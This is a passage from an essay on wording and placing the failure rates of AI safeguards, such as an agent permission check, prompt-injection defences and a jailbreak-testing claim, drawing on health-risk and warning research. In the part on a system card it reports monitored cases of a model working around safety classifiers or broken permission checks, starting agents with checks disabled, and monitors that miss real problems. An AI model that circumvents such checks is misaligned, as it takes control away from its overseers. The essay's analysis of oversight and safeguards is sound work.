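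*Scope, Methods, and Overview Findings for the Making Numbers Meaningful Evidence Review* (2025) introduces the largest recent review of this research, which covers more than 300 articles on health probabilities. Ancker, Benda and colleagues sorted the findings by what readers had to do, such as judge one probability or compare two. This is a sensible way to handle the conflicting results, and developers can choose formats the same way. Percentages suit comparing two models, while someone who wants to know what to expect in a month of use needs a count.

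Percentages can make a danger feel abstract. In *Violence risk assessment and risk communication*, Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000) asked forensic clinicians whether to discharge a psychiatric patient. 21% refused when they read that similar patients had a 20% chance of committing violence, and 41% refused when they read that 20 of every 100 such patients would do so. The count probably made the clinicians picture violent people. A developer could use this effect to make a risk feel larger or smaller, so it is safest to give both forms, as in "missed 17% of dangerous actions (9 of 52)".

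Developers should also report failures before successes, because readers need to plan for the failures. In OpenAI's internal prompt-injection test, Astra scored 99.79% and its predecessor 96.23%. Both scores look excellent, which hides an eighteenfold drop in successful attacks, from 3.77% to 0.21%.

### Relative and absolute risk

A relative risk compares two rates, while absolute risks give the rates themselves. If a drug reduces deaths from 2% to 1%, its maker can advertise "50% fewer deaths" or a reduction of one percentage point. In *The framing effect of relative and absolute risk* (1993), Malenka, Baron and colleagues told 470 patients about two equally effective drugs, describing the benefit of one in relative terms and the other in absolute terms. About 57% preferred the first drug, and about 15% preferred the second.

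Akl, Oxman and colleagues (2011) reviewed 35 studies in *Using alternative statistical formats for presenting risks and risk reductions*. Readers thought a risk reduction was larger and found it more persuasive when it was given in relative rather than absolute terms, but they understood it no better. OpenAI's claim of "roughly half as many flags" for Astra is relative. In absolute terms, flags fell from 0.13% of tasks to 0.06%.

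That example makes the relative claim look inflated, but absolute differences can mislead too. For a company that runs a million tasks a month, a reduction of 0.07 percentage points means about 700 fewer flags a month, even though the percentage sounds trivial. Developers should report the absolute rates before and after the reduction so that readers can work out both the relative and absolute differences.

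Schwartz, Woloshin and Welch (2009) tested this approach in *Using a Drug Facts Box to Communicate Drug Benefits and Harms*. Their box is a one-page table showing the chance of each benefit and side effect for people who take the drug and for a comparison group. In two randomised trials with about 450 people in total, one group read real drug advertisements and the other read advertisements with a facts box replacing the usual small print.

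In the first trial, of two heartburn drugs, 68% of the people with a box chose the more effective drug, compared with 31% of the control group. In the second, 72% of the people with a box correctly stated how much a statin reduced risk, compared with 9% of the control group. Most of the control group overestimated the statin's benefit, and 65% of them did so by a factor of ten or more. The box contained several useful changes, so the trials don't prove that absolute rates alone caused the improvement.

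A similar box for auto mode would have one column for the check and another for typical users who click through prompts. The first row would show that 11% of dangerous commands got through with auto mode and 86% with the paid testers. The second row would show the share of harmless commands that each blocked, with the testers' cell left blank because Anthropic hasn't published that figure. Readers would notice the missing figure more easily in a table than in an article.

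### Whether stated uncertainty costs trust

Developers may worry that people will stop believing a number if it comes with a range. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments that tested this with 5,780 people, including one experiment on the BBC News website. The researchers varied whether statements about subjects such as migration and global warming included a numerical range, a verbal warning that the figure was uncertain, or neither.

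Readers noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and the source fell only a little, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words. For a safeguard, "17%, and plausibly anywhere from 9% to 30%" is therefore better than "about 17%, though this figure is uncertain". The range also lets an administrator plan for 30%.

*A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) found that ranges and similar technical statements of uncertainty usually had neutral or positive effects, while news of disagreement among experts tended to have negative ones. A developer should therefore expect a negative effect on readers when it reports that an outside tester disagrees with its assessment. It should still report the disagreement, because trust that depends on hiding it leads to over-reliance.

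Stating uncertainty early may protect trust later. In *When evidence changes* (2024), Dries, McDowell and colleagues found that people lost less trust after the evidence changed if the original message had mentioned uncertainty. This should matter to AI developers because their evidence changes whenever someone finds a new attack.

### When the risk comes from an adversary

Some of these findings probably apply to AI with little change. People who misread "1 in 384" in a clinic will misread it in a system card. Numbers and formats also mattered in the experiments on intelligence forecasts and on patients' risk of violence, which, like some AI risks, involved dangers from other people. Friedman and colleagues found that security professionals were less willing to support risky actions when they read numerical probabilities instead of words.

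But attacks, unlike side effects, can change in response to what a developer publishes. If 2.5% of patients got constipation from a drug last year, about 2.5% will probably get it next year. An attacker who reads that a safeguard fails mostly on long coding tasks can concentrate on those, and the published rate will soon be too low. A failure rate for attacks therefore needs a date and a description of the attacker. A range such as 9% to 30% also doesn't allow for new attacks, though readers used to opinion polls may assume it does.

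Natural frequencies also work partly because patients can imagine themselves as one of the 1,000 people described. Attackers choose their victims, so a bank's risk may differ from the average for 1,000 users and needs a separate sentence.

The units are unfamiliar too. Most people know what a patient is, but few outside the field could say what counts as an attempt, a scenario or a completion. Changing the format of a number won't help readers who don't know what the developer counted.

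### Three statements rewritten

The executive summary of the Fable 5.1 card contains a comparison, a bare percentage and a "not found" statement, and the research suggests improvements to all three. In the comparison, Anthropic calls the model "our most robust model to date" on an outside prompt-injection benchmark. A better version would be:

> In an outside test, attackers with 15 tries succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1 and 4.8% of the time against Opus 5. In our hardest coding test, an attacker with 200 tries per task succeeded in 90% of tasks (36 of 40).

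The original would be equally true if the rates were 89% and 90%, so the rewrite gives both actual rates. It uses percentages because readers need to compare the figures, and adds a count where the test was small. Its second sentence is there because many people use the model for coding and would otherwise apply the 1.0% to their own work. Anthropic could still add that Fable 5.1 did best, since nothing in the research suggests that a comparison does harm once readers have the rates.

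The bare percentage concerns the model's conduct inside the company. Monitors caught "rare" cases of it working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and "very rare" cases of it starting other agents with those checks disabled. Anthropic adds that these "occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions". A completion is one response from the model. A better version would be:

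> Our monitors caught the model getting around a safety check in fewer than 10 of every 100,000 responses they examined. The monitors miss some cases, so the true rate is probably higher.

Many people can't picture 0.01%. *The Role of Numeracy in Understanding the Benefit of Screening Mammography* (Schwartz, Woloshin and colleagues, 1997) found that only 20% of the women tested could convert 1 in 1,000 into a percentage. The rewrite uses a whole number of cases instead of "1 in 10,000". It also drops "rare" and "very rare", because patients who read "rare" in a leaflet estimated the risk at 18%.

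The sentence about missed cases matters more than the format. Citing the August risk report, thezvi writes that the second stage of Anthropic's monitoring cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases also discards most of the real problems that the first stage found. If the same system produced the 0.01%, the true rate for some kinds of misconduct could be more than twice the reported one. That rate would still be small, but readers should know that the 0.01% includes only what the monitors caught.

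The third statement reads "We have not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1." Anthropic would have to fill in the gaps in a better version:

> By [date], [number] testers had spent [number] hours trying to get past Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards. None found a way to [what a "critical" jailbreak would allow], though someone still may. They did find [number] less serious ways past the safeguards.

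Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, asked people to judge arguments such as that a drug was safe because tests had found no side effects. People were more convinced by 50 tests than by one, so they do consider the amount of testing when they are told about it. Anthropic doesn't give that information in its summary. It also leaves the definition of "critical severity" to a linked page, which most readers won't open. If the statement itself included the definition and the number of less serious jailbreaks, readers could see how much the word "critical" leaves out.

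## Placing the statement so that it changes what users do

A user can understand a risk statement and still let an agent use a payment system unsupervised. In most experiments on whether such statements change behaviour, participants answer a question, see an AI's answer and decide whether to change their own. Users of a permission check don't form their own view of each command, so the results apply to them only roughly, but they still give a fair idea of which statements change people's behaviour and not just their opinion of the system.

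### What a stated accuracy changes

In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019), Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach asked 1,994 people to predict whether speed daters would want to meet again. Each person made a prediction, saw a model's prediction and could then revise their own. Some read that the model had been right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time on earlier data, and others read nothing about its accuracy. Everyone saw the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour came from the stated figure.

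People who read that the model was 90% or 95% accurate followed it more often, but those who read 60% or 70% behaved much like those given no figure. Even the high figures had only a modest effect. *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) summarises the results as a rise in agreement with the model from about 75% to about 80%. Readers evidently sort accuracy figures into "high" and "not high", so a developer shouldn't expect 83% and 89% to produce different behaviour.

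Halfway through the experiment, participants learned that the model had been right 80% of the time. Before this, the model's stated accuracy explained 6.1% of the variation in how often people switched to its answer. Afterwards, it explained 1.4%. In a second experiment, with 757 people, the difference between a stated accuracy of 60% and one of 90% no longer had a detectable effect once participants had seen the model be right only 55% of the time.

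Trusting experience over a label makes sense when the experience is accurate. Yin and colleagues gave their participants a scorecard, but users of a permission check never get one and rarely notice a miss. The check will therefore tend to look nearly perfect to them, and they will tend to discount the published miss rate. A developer could supply the missing feedback with a monthly list of actions that the check allowed but a slower, later review flags as misses.

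Explaining the figure better doesn't seem to help much. In a study by He and colleagues, 281 people did a loan-prediction task with a system that was right 75% of the time, and some of them were given analogies to explain what 75% meant. The analogies didn't improve appropriate reliance, and a second study with 248 people confirmed this. The researchers suspect that people relied too little on the system because they overestimated their own skill. If so, users who think they review commands carefully will dismiss auto mode's 89% however clearly Anthropic explains it. The figure for the paid testers, who caught 13.6% of the same commands, is more likely to change their minds.

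People also can't tell from an overall rate which commands to worry about. Slides from the Origen Workshop summarize the research as showing that a performance figure changes how much people rely on a system overall but doesn't help them distinguish its correct outputs from its incorrect ones.

### Hedged answers

A hedge is attached to a single answer, so it could in principle help with that. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer eight medical questions. Most participants had help from a fictional AI search engine that was wrong half the time. For one group, half of the engine's answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but".

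| | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with impersonal hedges ("There is uncertainty, but") | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | Not applicable | 74.2% |

First-person hedges recovered most of the accuracy people lost by using a bad search engine. Impersonal hedges had a weaker effect that could be due to chance. The researchers attached the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other. Hedges that reflected the system's real uncertainty would probably have helped more.

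*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) compares ways of showing uncertainty for each case. People who saw the AI's probability for its prediction overcame 37.5% of its mistakes, compared with 16.2% for people who saw a written explanation. But those who saw the probability also accepted fewer of the AI's correct predictions (75.8% against 84.2%), and overall accuracy did not differ significantly.

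A permission check could offer something similar, because its classifier effectively scores each command before allowing it. Auto mode could mark the commands that only just passed, and a user could review those at the end of a session. This wouldn't catch commands that passed easily because the classifier misclassified them as permitted by the user.

### "Can make mistakes"

The simplest warning is one fixed sentence, and the evidence on it is mixed. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) tested such a disclaimer alongside two more elaborate interventions in a study of 400 people. The disclaimer appeared after each piece of AI advice and reminded people to verify the advice and adapt it to their problem. The tasks were answering hard logic questions from a law school admission test and guessing how many beans were in a jar.

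The researchers scored each group with a ratio:

appropriate reliance ratio = share of correct advice followed / share of wrong advice followed

A ratio of 1 means people follow good and bad advice equally often. On the logic questions, people without a disclaimer followed 66% of the correct advice and 56% of the wrong advice, for a ratio of 1.17. With the disclaimer, they followed 71% and 44%, and the ratio rose to 1.62. Neither of the other interventions raised the ratio significantly. On the bean jars, the disclaimer didn't produce a significant improvement.

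So a plain reminder can work, at least on people who haven't seen it before. Participants answered four questions, typically within ten minutes, and Bo and colleagues expect the effect to fade as people get used to the disclaimer.

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested the wording familiar to ChatGPT users. They gave 186 medical students three ambiguous cases, asked them to choose between two diagnoses for each, and then showed them advice, supposedly from ChatGPT, favouring the one they had rejected. Students changed their diagnosis 15.3% of the time without the warning and 15.9% with it. The title overstates this result. Students ignored most of the advice even without the warning, so there was little room for it to reduce their reliance, and the confidence interval includes both a halving and a doubling of the odds of switching.

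The largest recent experiment is more discouraging. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people talked to a chatbot about a real quarrel, and the chatbot always took their side. A banner stayed above the chat throughout. One version disclosed only that the chatbot was AI, and it had no detectable effect on anything. A second added that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and a third also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being.

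Both fuller warnings made people trust the chatbot less, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations depending on the measure. But people remained about as convinced they were right, and were no more willing to apologise or make amends. A small effect on conviction remains possible, since the interval for the strongest warning runs from a reduction of 0.20 standard deviations to an increase of 0.02. Ibrahim and colleagues worry that such labels give a "false sense of protection". A developer that only asked users how much they trusted the product would have judged these warnings a success.

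Moving a general disclaimer around the page may not make it more effective, though the evidence is poor. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) showed 52 people short passages of advice with a disclaimer above, below in bold, below in ordinary type, or nowhere. Placement made no significant difference to how much people said the disclaimer had influenced them. But people who saw no disclaimer rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, so the question can't have measured influence well. The more useful finding is that some participants took the disclaimer as a sign that the AI was honest about its limits and trusted it more.

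### Naming the case that fails

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested a more specific statement. Their 225 participants identified fake reviews or classified satellite images or birds. Some worked with an AI and were told it was 90% accurate. One group also saw a note whenever an item belonged to a type the AI handled badly, giving the AI's accuracy on that type.

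The notes could raise the accuracy of the person and the AI together, because people corrected more of the AI's mistakes on the items with notes and relied on it more for the rest. Appropriate reliance requires people to be more careful on some items and less on others, whereas a general disclaimer tends to make them warier of everything. The notes had no significant effect on how much people said they trusted the AI.

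Each group had only 25 people per task. The benefit also depended on whether people could fix a mistake once they knew about it, so a note that auto mode often misjudges complicated network commands won't help someone who can't read those commands. And because each note appeared beside the item it described, the study can't separate the effect of a note's content from the effect of its timing. Still, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, which compares 18 studies, similarly finds that general warnings are the weakest intervention and that cues about where the AI fails are promising but little tested.

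The banner about flattery shows that a description of the failure isn't sufficient on its own. It described what the chatbot did wrong, but it couldn't point to the sentence where this was happening, and it didn't suggest anything to do about it. Cabrera and colleagues recommend notes that users can act on, that are short, and that cover only common or serious failures. For auto mode, "can make mistakes" would meet only the second condition. A better statement would be:

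> Auto mode can mistake a loose request for permission to delete. Before you ask for a clean-up, list what Claude may remove.

This is based on the commonest cause of the misses that Anthropic examined in March, and a user can follow it in ten seconds.

### At setup or at the moment of decision

Users probably read Anthropic's one-time notice about auto mode when nothing is at stake, and may need it months later. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who then received ChatGPT suggestions with planted errors still reasoned significantly worse than those who received correct ones. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat. But if people are this vulnerable after 20 hours of training, one notice at setup is unlikely to do much.

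In *You've Been Warned*, a 2008 experiment, Egelman, Cranor and Hong sent fake phishing emails to 60 people whose browsers showed different warnings. Among people whose warning blocked the page and required a choice, 79% heeded it, but only one person heeded a warning that didn't block the page. The words "auto mode on" in a status bar are closer to the second kind of warning because they don't interrupt the user.

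When an interruption keeps recurring, people habituate to it, and their response weakens. Anderson, Vance and colleagues measured this in a brain scanner for *From Warning to Wallpaper* (2016). Activity in regions involved in attention fell as a security warning was repeated, but it fell less when the warning's appearance kept changing. A second experiment, which tracked mouse movements on people's own computers, also found less habituation to the changing warning. Habituation starts within a few exposures and happens without people deciding to be careless, so telling them to pay attention is a weak remedy.

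The same thing seems to happen with AI agents. In Anthropic's study, testers caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) also found habituation in the behaviour of people who review AI-written code. Their approval rates followed a steady trend, but the language of their reviews did not get worse, so a manager who judged them by how thorough their comments sounded would not have noticed the habituation.

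People don't ignore every warning they see often. In their 2013 paper *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt studied more than 25 million browser warnings. Users clicked through about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and about a quarter of Chrome's. They clicked through 70% of Chrome's warnings about faulty security certificates, which often concern harmless sites. People apparently learn which warnings tend to matter, so a developer should care most about the share of its notices that precede real danger.

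The programmer's agent in the earlier example takes 50,000 actions a year, five of them dangerous. A notice on every action would be warranted once in 10,000 times, and nobody would read it for long. Suppose instead that it appeared only on the 1% of actions that touch something marked as important, and that these included half of the dangerous actions (both figures are invented). It would then appear 500 times a year, and an average of 2.5 of those actions would be dangerous, or one in 200. That is 50 times the earlier rate, but nearly all the notices would still be false alarms.

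A developer could cut these further by showing the notice once per task, when the agent first gets access to a marked system. Users or their administrators would have to do the marking, since the developer doesn't know which database runs the payroll. The notice could read:

> This task can change a system your company marked as critical. In our tests, auto mode missed 9 of 52 actions that went beyond what the user wanted. Do you want to approve each action yourself for this task?

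The notice should include a button that changes the mode. OpenAI similarly puts its "Elevated Risk" label on the screen where a developer decides whether to give Codex internet access. Such a notice interrupts people only when they have a decision to make, without bringing back the frequent prompts that auto mode is meant to remove.

### What users infer from a name

Users see a feature's name far more often than any notice about it. In 2019 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US car insurers fund, surveyed more than 2,000 drivers about five driver-assistance systems. It told them the systems' names but not who made them or what they did. For Tesla's "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the others ("Super Cruise", "Driving Assistant Plus", "ProPILOT Assist" and "Traffic Jam Assist"). About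 6% thought it would be fine to nap while using Autopilot, compared with 3% for the others.

All five systems required an attentive driver. The only one designed for hands-free driving was Super Cruise, so the names misled people about the differences between the systems as well as about how capable they were. (Regulators have treated "Autopilot" as an advertising claim for this reason.)

The survey asked about names alone, but people who own the product know more about it than its name. When the IIHS surveyed regular users in 2022, 53% of those with Super Cruise said they were comfortable treating the car as fully self-driving, compared with 42% for Autopilot and 12% for ProPILOT Assist. Advertising and the system's behaviour evidently shape beliefs too, so users may expect too much of a system even if its name is modest. In AI, *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What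 Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) shows that the way a message presents a language model changes what people think it is capable of, though the effects on reliance were less clear.

Like "Autopilot", the name "auto mode" describes what the machine does alone and leaves out the human. Someone who knows only the name could reasonably conclude that the agent no longer needs watching. A name with "assist" or "check" in it would at least imply that a person is still responsible. "Auto mode" doesn't contain the word "safe", though, so it isn't a direct claim about how many dangerous commands get through.

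"Lockdown Mode" is a stronger claim. It is fairly accurate about data leaving ChatGPT, but users may wrongly assume that it also keeps all hidden instructions out. The name might also put off the ordinary people to whom OpenAI now recommends the setting, because "lockdown" suggests an emergency and they only want to do something routine, such as upload a contract.

A frightening name also has a limited effect. The command-line option that turns off Claude Code's permission checks is called "dangerously skip permissions", but a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. The word "dangerously" didn't deter users who were tired of prompts, though more people might have used the option under a milder name.

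### Whether people become careless

Some people argue that developers should say as little as possible about their safeguards, because people who feel protected take more risks. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers had offset the benefits of car safety regulation by driving more dangerously. This reasoning suggests that users will stop looking for dangerous commands if they read that a check catches 89% of them, but will stay alert if they are told nothing.

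There is some evidence that people take less care when technology helps them. In a study of Munich taxis, drivers with anti-lock brakes had about as many accidents as drivers without them, and observers rated the driving of those with anti-lock brakes as riskier. In the medical search experiment by Kim and colleagues, people without the AI reported doing their own internet search for 93% of the questions, compared with 19% for people with it. When the AI was wrong, 33% of the people who had it answered correctly, compared with 65% of those who didn't.

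*On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), a study of people trying to detect deception, found that stating any accuracy made people trust the machine more than stating none, even when the figure was 50%. Explaining the figure in terms of frequencies largely removed this effect at 50%, which is another reason to write "missed 9 of 52" beside the percentage.

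Some other safety measures don't seem to have this effect. A 2019 review by Esmaeilikia and colleagues covered 23 studies of whether bicycle helmets make cyclists take more risks. Eighteen didn't support the idea, three were mixed and two supported it. James Hedlund's 2000 review *Risky business* may explain why findings differ. He reasoned that people respond to a safety measure by taking more risks only if they notice it, it affects them, they have something to gain from the extra risk, and they are free to take it. Auto mode meets all four conditions, and what users gain is the hours they save by not reading commands.

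But even if users stopped looking entirely, they would lose only part of the benefit. Suppose a user working alone misses 50 of every 100 dangerous commands. If the check misses 11% and the user stays just as careful, about 5.5 get past both, assuming their mistakes are independent. If the user stops looking, 11 get through. The extra 5.5 are about an eighth of the 44.5 that the check would have stopped from getting through had the user stayed careful.

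The more serious danger is that users become less careful about things the safeguard doesn't cover. Auto mode doesn't check file edits inside the project folder, and a user who has stopped reading commands has probably stopped reading edits too. For those edits, misses then rise from 50 in 100 to all 100. Developers should therefore state what a safeguard doesn't check close to where they give its success rate.

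Silence wouldn't solve the problem. Users notice when the prompts stop, and participants in the search experiment stopped searching because they had an answer in front of them, though they had read no claim about its accuracy. Hedging led people to search more. Those who saw first-person hedges searched for themselves on 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others. The argument for silence has some force against publishing only the successes, but very little against publishing the misses.

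### Whether frank warnings drive people away

Developers may fear the opposite, that users who read about the misses will abandon the safeguard for something worse. First-person hedges made the search engine's users more accurate but lowered their willingness to use it again from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale. In the experiment by Bo and colleagues, all three interventions made people rate the advice as less helpful.

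With auto mode, a few departures could undo a lot of good. Suppose a warning halves the misses of the users who stay, from 11% to 5.5%, because they take over the riskiest tasks themselves. A share *s* of users leaves and goes back to clicking through prompts, where the paid testers missed 86%. The warning does more harm than good once

0.86*s* + 0.055(1 − *s*) > 0.11

which happens when *s* is above about 7%. If the leavers turn off all checks instead, the limit is about 6%.

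It is doubtful that so many users would leave. In the speed-dating experiment, people who read that the model was right only 60% of the time followed it about as often as people who read nothing. The notes about failing cases even made people rely on the AI more in other cases. Willingness to use a fictional search engine again is also a weak predictor of whether a programmer will give up a tool that saves hours. Some of those who leave will be careful reviewers, whose own review may protect them better than auto mode does.

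The calculation does show why a frank warning needs a baseline. If the warning includes the paid testers' miss rate, users can see that going back to clicking through prompts is usually a bad choice. The comparison takes one sentence and belongs on the screen where users change modes, because that is where they switch away from the feature.

### How strong the support is

None of these experiments tested a statement about a safeguard that runs while its user does something else, so the ratings below are judgements about how well each placement would work for an AI safeguard, based on experiments on AI advice and browser warnings.

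| Placement | Main evidence | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Overall rate, shown at setup | Yin and colleagues: three large experiments | Good for adjusting overall reliance, though experience dilutes it; none for spotting individual misses |
| General disclaimer, always visible | Bo and colleagues: helped on one task of two. Kıyak and colleagues: no detectable effect | Weak, and likely to fade |
| Description of a failure, always visible | Ibrahim and colleagues: less trust, no clear change in influence | Weak for changing behaviour |
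| Hedge on a single output | Kim and colleagues: accuracy up nine points | Moderate, at some cost in willingness to use the product |
| Failing case, named when it comes up | Cabrera and colleagues: improvement through both caution and reliance | Promising, but from small groups |
| Interruption before a risky step | Browser studies by Egelman and colleagues and by Akhawe and Felt | Strong in browsers if most warnings are worth heeding; untested for agents |

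If a developer has room for only two statements, the first should give the miss rate and its baseline on the screen where users turn the safeguard on. The second should appear when a task reaches something important and describe the kind of case in which the safeguard fails. The permanent line at the bottom of the window can stay because it does no harm, but the developer shouldn't count it as a precaution.

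## Testing a draft statement on readers before release

Experiments on speed dating and browser warnings can suggest how to word and place a risk statement, but a product team has to test its own draft on readers to find out whether the draft works. A comprehension test with about 20 people shows whether readers can find and explain a safeguard's limit. A reliance test with several hundred people shows whether readers trust the safeguard in the right cases.

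Suppose a company is about to release an assistant that sends email for its users. A feature called Outbox Check holds back messages that would give private information to the wrong person. The company has two drafts for the screen where users turn the feature on. (The feature and all its figures are invented.) Draft A is a bare headline rate:

> Outbox Check stops 92% of messages that would leak private information.

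Draft B gives the rate, the test population, a baseline and an action:

> In our tests, Outbox Check missed 40 (8%) of 500 work emails that would have leaked private information. People who skimmed the same emails missed 150 (30%). Most of the leaks Outbox Check missed were in attachments, so we recommend opening attachments yourself before they go outside your company.

### Can readers find the limit and explain it?

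European law already requires drug makers to consult patients about the leaflet in each medicine box. The European Commission's readability guideline, which Kosovo's medicines agency AKPPM (2025) also publishes, describes one way to do it. An interviewer sees one person at a time, for no more than 45 minutes, and asks 12 to 15 questions aloud. The questions are worded and ordered differently from the leaflet. Participants look for each answer in the leaflet and, where appropriate, put it in their own words. After a pilot with three to six people, the company tests and revises the leaflet until a group of ten does well, then tests the same version on ten new people.

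A draft passes if 90% of participants find the information and 90% of those understand it. This means 81% of all participants must do both, which the guideline treats as 16 out of 20. Every question has to reach this mark, so a company can't make up for a poorly understood warning with a clear paragraph on storage.

For a short risk statement, three questions may be enough:

- Of every 100 emails that would leak private information, about how many would get past the check?
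- Which emails did the company use to work that out?
- The assistant is about to send a signed contract to a supplier. What, if anything, would you do first?

The question about the contract matters most, because it asks readers to recognise a task they shouldn't trust the feature with. The European Commission's *Guidance concerning consultations with target patient groups for the package leaflet* (2006) likewise calls for readers to describe the action they would take. *User test*, a set of slides by Sherwood, an assessor at Sweden's medicines regulator, advises against yes/no questions and questions that people can answer with "talk to your doctor". For an AI product, the equivalent is a question that people can answer with "be careful".

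The team should write its test questions before the drafts and base them on what users need to do. If it bases them on the text instead, they will miss whatever the text leaves out. Draft A, which doesn't mention attachments, will then pass because nobody will ask its readers about them. The team should also set its pass marks in advance, as the British medicines rules in the *User Testing Policy on Patient Information Leaflets for Parallel Importers* require.

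A randomised trial suggests that this kind of testing greatly improves a text. In *Can user testing of a clinical trial patient information sheet make it...* (2011), Knapp, Raynor and colleagues revised the information sheet for a real leukaemia trial twice after testing it on members of the public. They then gave 116 new people either the original or the revised sheet and asked them 21 questions. Of those with the revised sheet, 66% found and understood everything, compared with 15% of those with the original.

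The trial also shows a weakness in the pass mark. Readers of the original answered 88% of the questions correctly, but most of them got at least one wrong, and many missed the same one. All 55 could say how they would receive one of the drugs, but only 18 could say what the drug trial was meant to find out. A team should therefore report the result for each question and also how many readers understood the whole statement.

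A test with 20 readers can reveal a confusing sentence, but it is too small to measure how many people understand it. If only 70% of all users would answer a question about the draft correctly, there is still a 24% chance that at least 16 of the 20 test readers will.

*The Challenges for EU User Testing Policies for Patient Information Leaflets* (Pelizzari, 2024) criticises other parts of the European system. Companies choose the participants, following only general instructions, and may test their own leaflets, which they want to pass. The interview room is unlike the place where people use the medicine, and companies need to test only one language version. AI developers could avoid much of this by hiring an outside firm and testing the statement in every language in which they publish it.

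### Do readers trust the check in the right cases?

Readers' answers about how far they would rely on the check only weakly predict what they do, although asking them is cheaper than observing their behavior. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's self-reported reliance explained only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed an AI's advice.

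In a reliance test, each reader sees one of the drafts, chosen at random, and then a series of emails. The reader decides whether each email is safe to send, sees the check's verdict, and makes a final decision. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, recommend recording the initial decision because otherwise nobody can tell whether the AI persuaded the person or merely agreed with them. They count only the cases where the two disagreed, and calculate two rates:

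relative AI reliance (RAIR) = times people switched to correct advice / times they were wrong at first and the advice was correct

relative self-reliance (RSR) = times people kept a correct decision / times they were right at first and the advice was wrong

Someone who relied perfectly would score 100% on both RSR and RAIR. Over-reliance is 1 − RSR, and under-reliance is 1 − RAIR. Suppose readers of each draft disagree with Outbox Check 100 times, and the check is right in 60 of those cases.

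| | Draft A | Draft B |
|---|---|---|
| Switched when the check was right | 48 of 60 (RAIR 80%) | 48 of 60 (RAIR 80%) |
| Kept their decision when the check was wrong | 24 of 40 (RSR 60%) | 28 of 40 (RSR 70%) |
| Correct final decisions | 72 of 100 | 76 of 100 |

Draft B reduces over-reliance from 40% to 30% without making readers ignore the check when it is right. Not every draft will achieve both, so a team needs to measure both rates. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised RAIR and lowered RSR. A combined score can hide differences like this. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by two to four percentage points, but people who saw them corrected wrong advice no more often than people who didn't.

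Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, ask a further question, which is whether people follow the AI too often or follow it in the wrong cases. They compare four scores:

- *R*₀, the better of the scores from always following the AI and always following one's own judgement
- *R*, the best possible score from choosing between the two case by case
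- *R*ₘ, the best possible score for someone who follows the AI exactly as often as the participants did
- *B*, the participants' actual score

From these they calculate two losses, each as a share of what good case-by-case choices could add:

reliance loss = (*R* − *R*ₘ) / (*R* − *R*₀)

discrimination loss = (*R*ₘ − *B*) / (*R* − *R*₀)

If each correct decision earns one point, always following Outbox Check would score 60 in the 100 disagreements and never following it would score 40, so *R*₀ is 60. Suppose 40 of the emails have attachments, and the check is right on 10 of those and on 50 of the other 60. An ideal reader would follow the check on emails without attachments, scoring 50, and ignore it on the rest, scoring 30, so *R* is 80.

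Readers of Draft A followed the check 64 times, 48 times rightly and 16 times wrongly. Even the best possible reader who followed it that often would have to trust it on four emails with attachments and would lose an average of half a point on each, so *R*ₘ is 78. The reliance loss is (80 − 78)/20 = 10%, and the discrimination loss is (78 − 72)/20 = 30%. Readers of Draft B followed the check 60 times, as often as the ideal reader, so they have no reliance loss. Their discrimination loss is (80 − 76)/20 = 20%.

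Most of Draft A's loss therefore comes from readers trusting the check on the wrong emails, and a general warning wouldn't fix that. Suppose the team added "can make mistakes" to Draft A, and readers then followed the check in 42 of the 60 cases where it was right and 12 of the 40 where it was wrong. Their RSR would match Draft B's at 70%, but they would make only 70 correct decisions, fewer than with the original Draft A. Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed an experiment with law school admission questions. Participants followed the AI too often, but this caused much less of their loss than following it on the wrong questions did.

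### What the two measures miss

Neither measure includes cases where the person and the safeguard are both wrong, which may be most of the danger with safeguards. Auto mode missed 116 dangerous commands in Anthropic's tester study. The testers had refused only six of them, so RSR would have left out the other 110.

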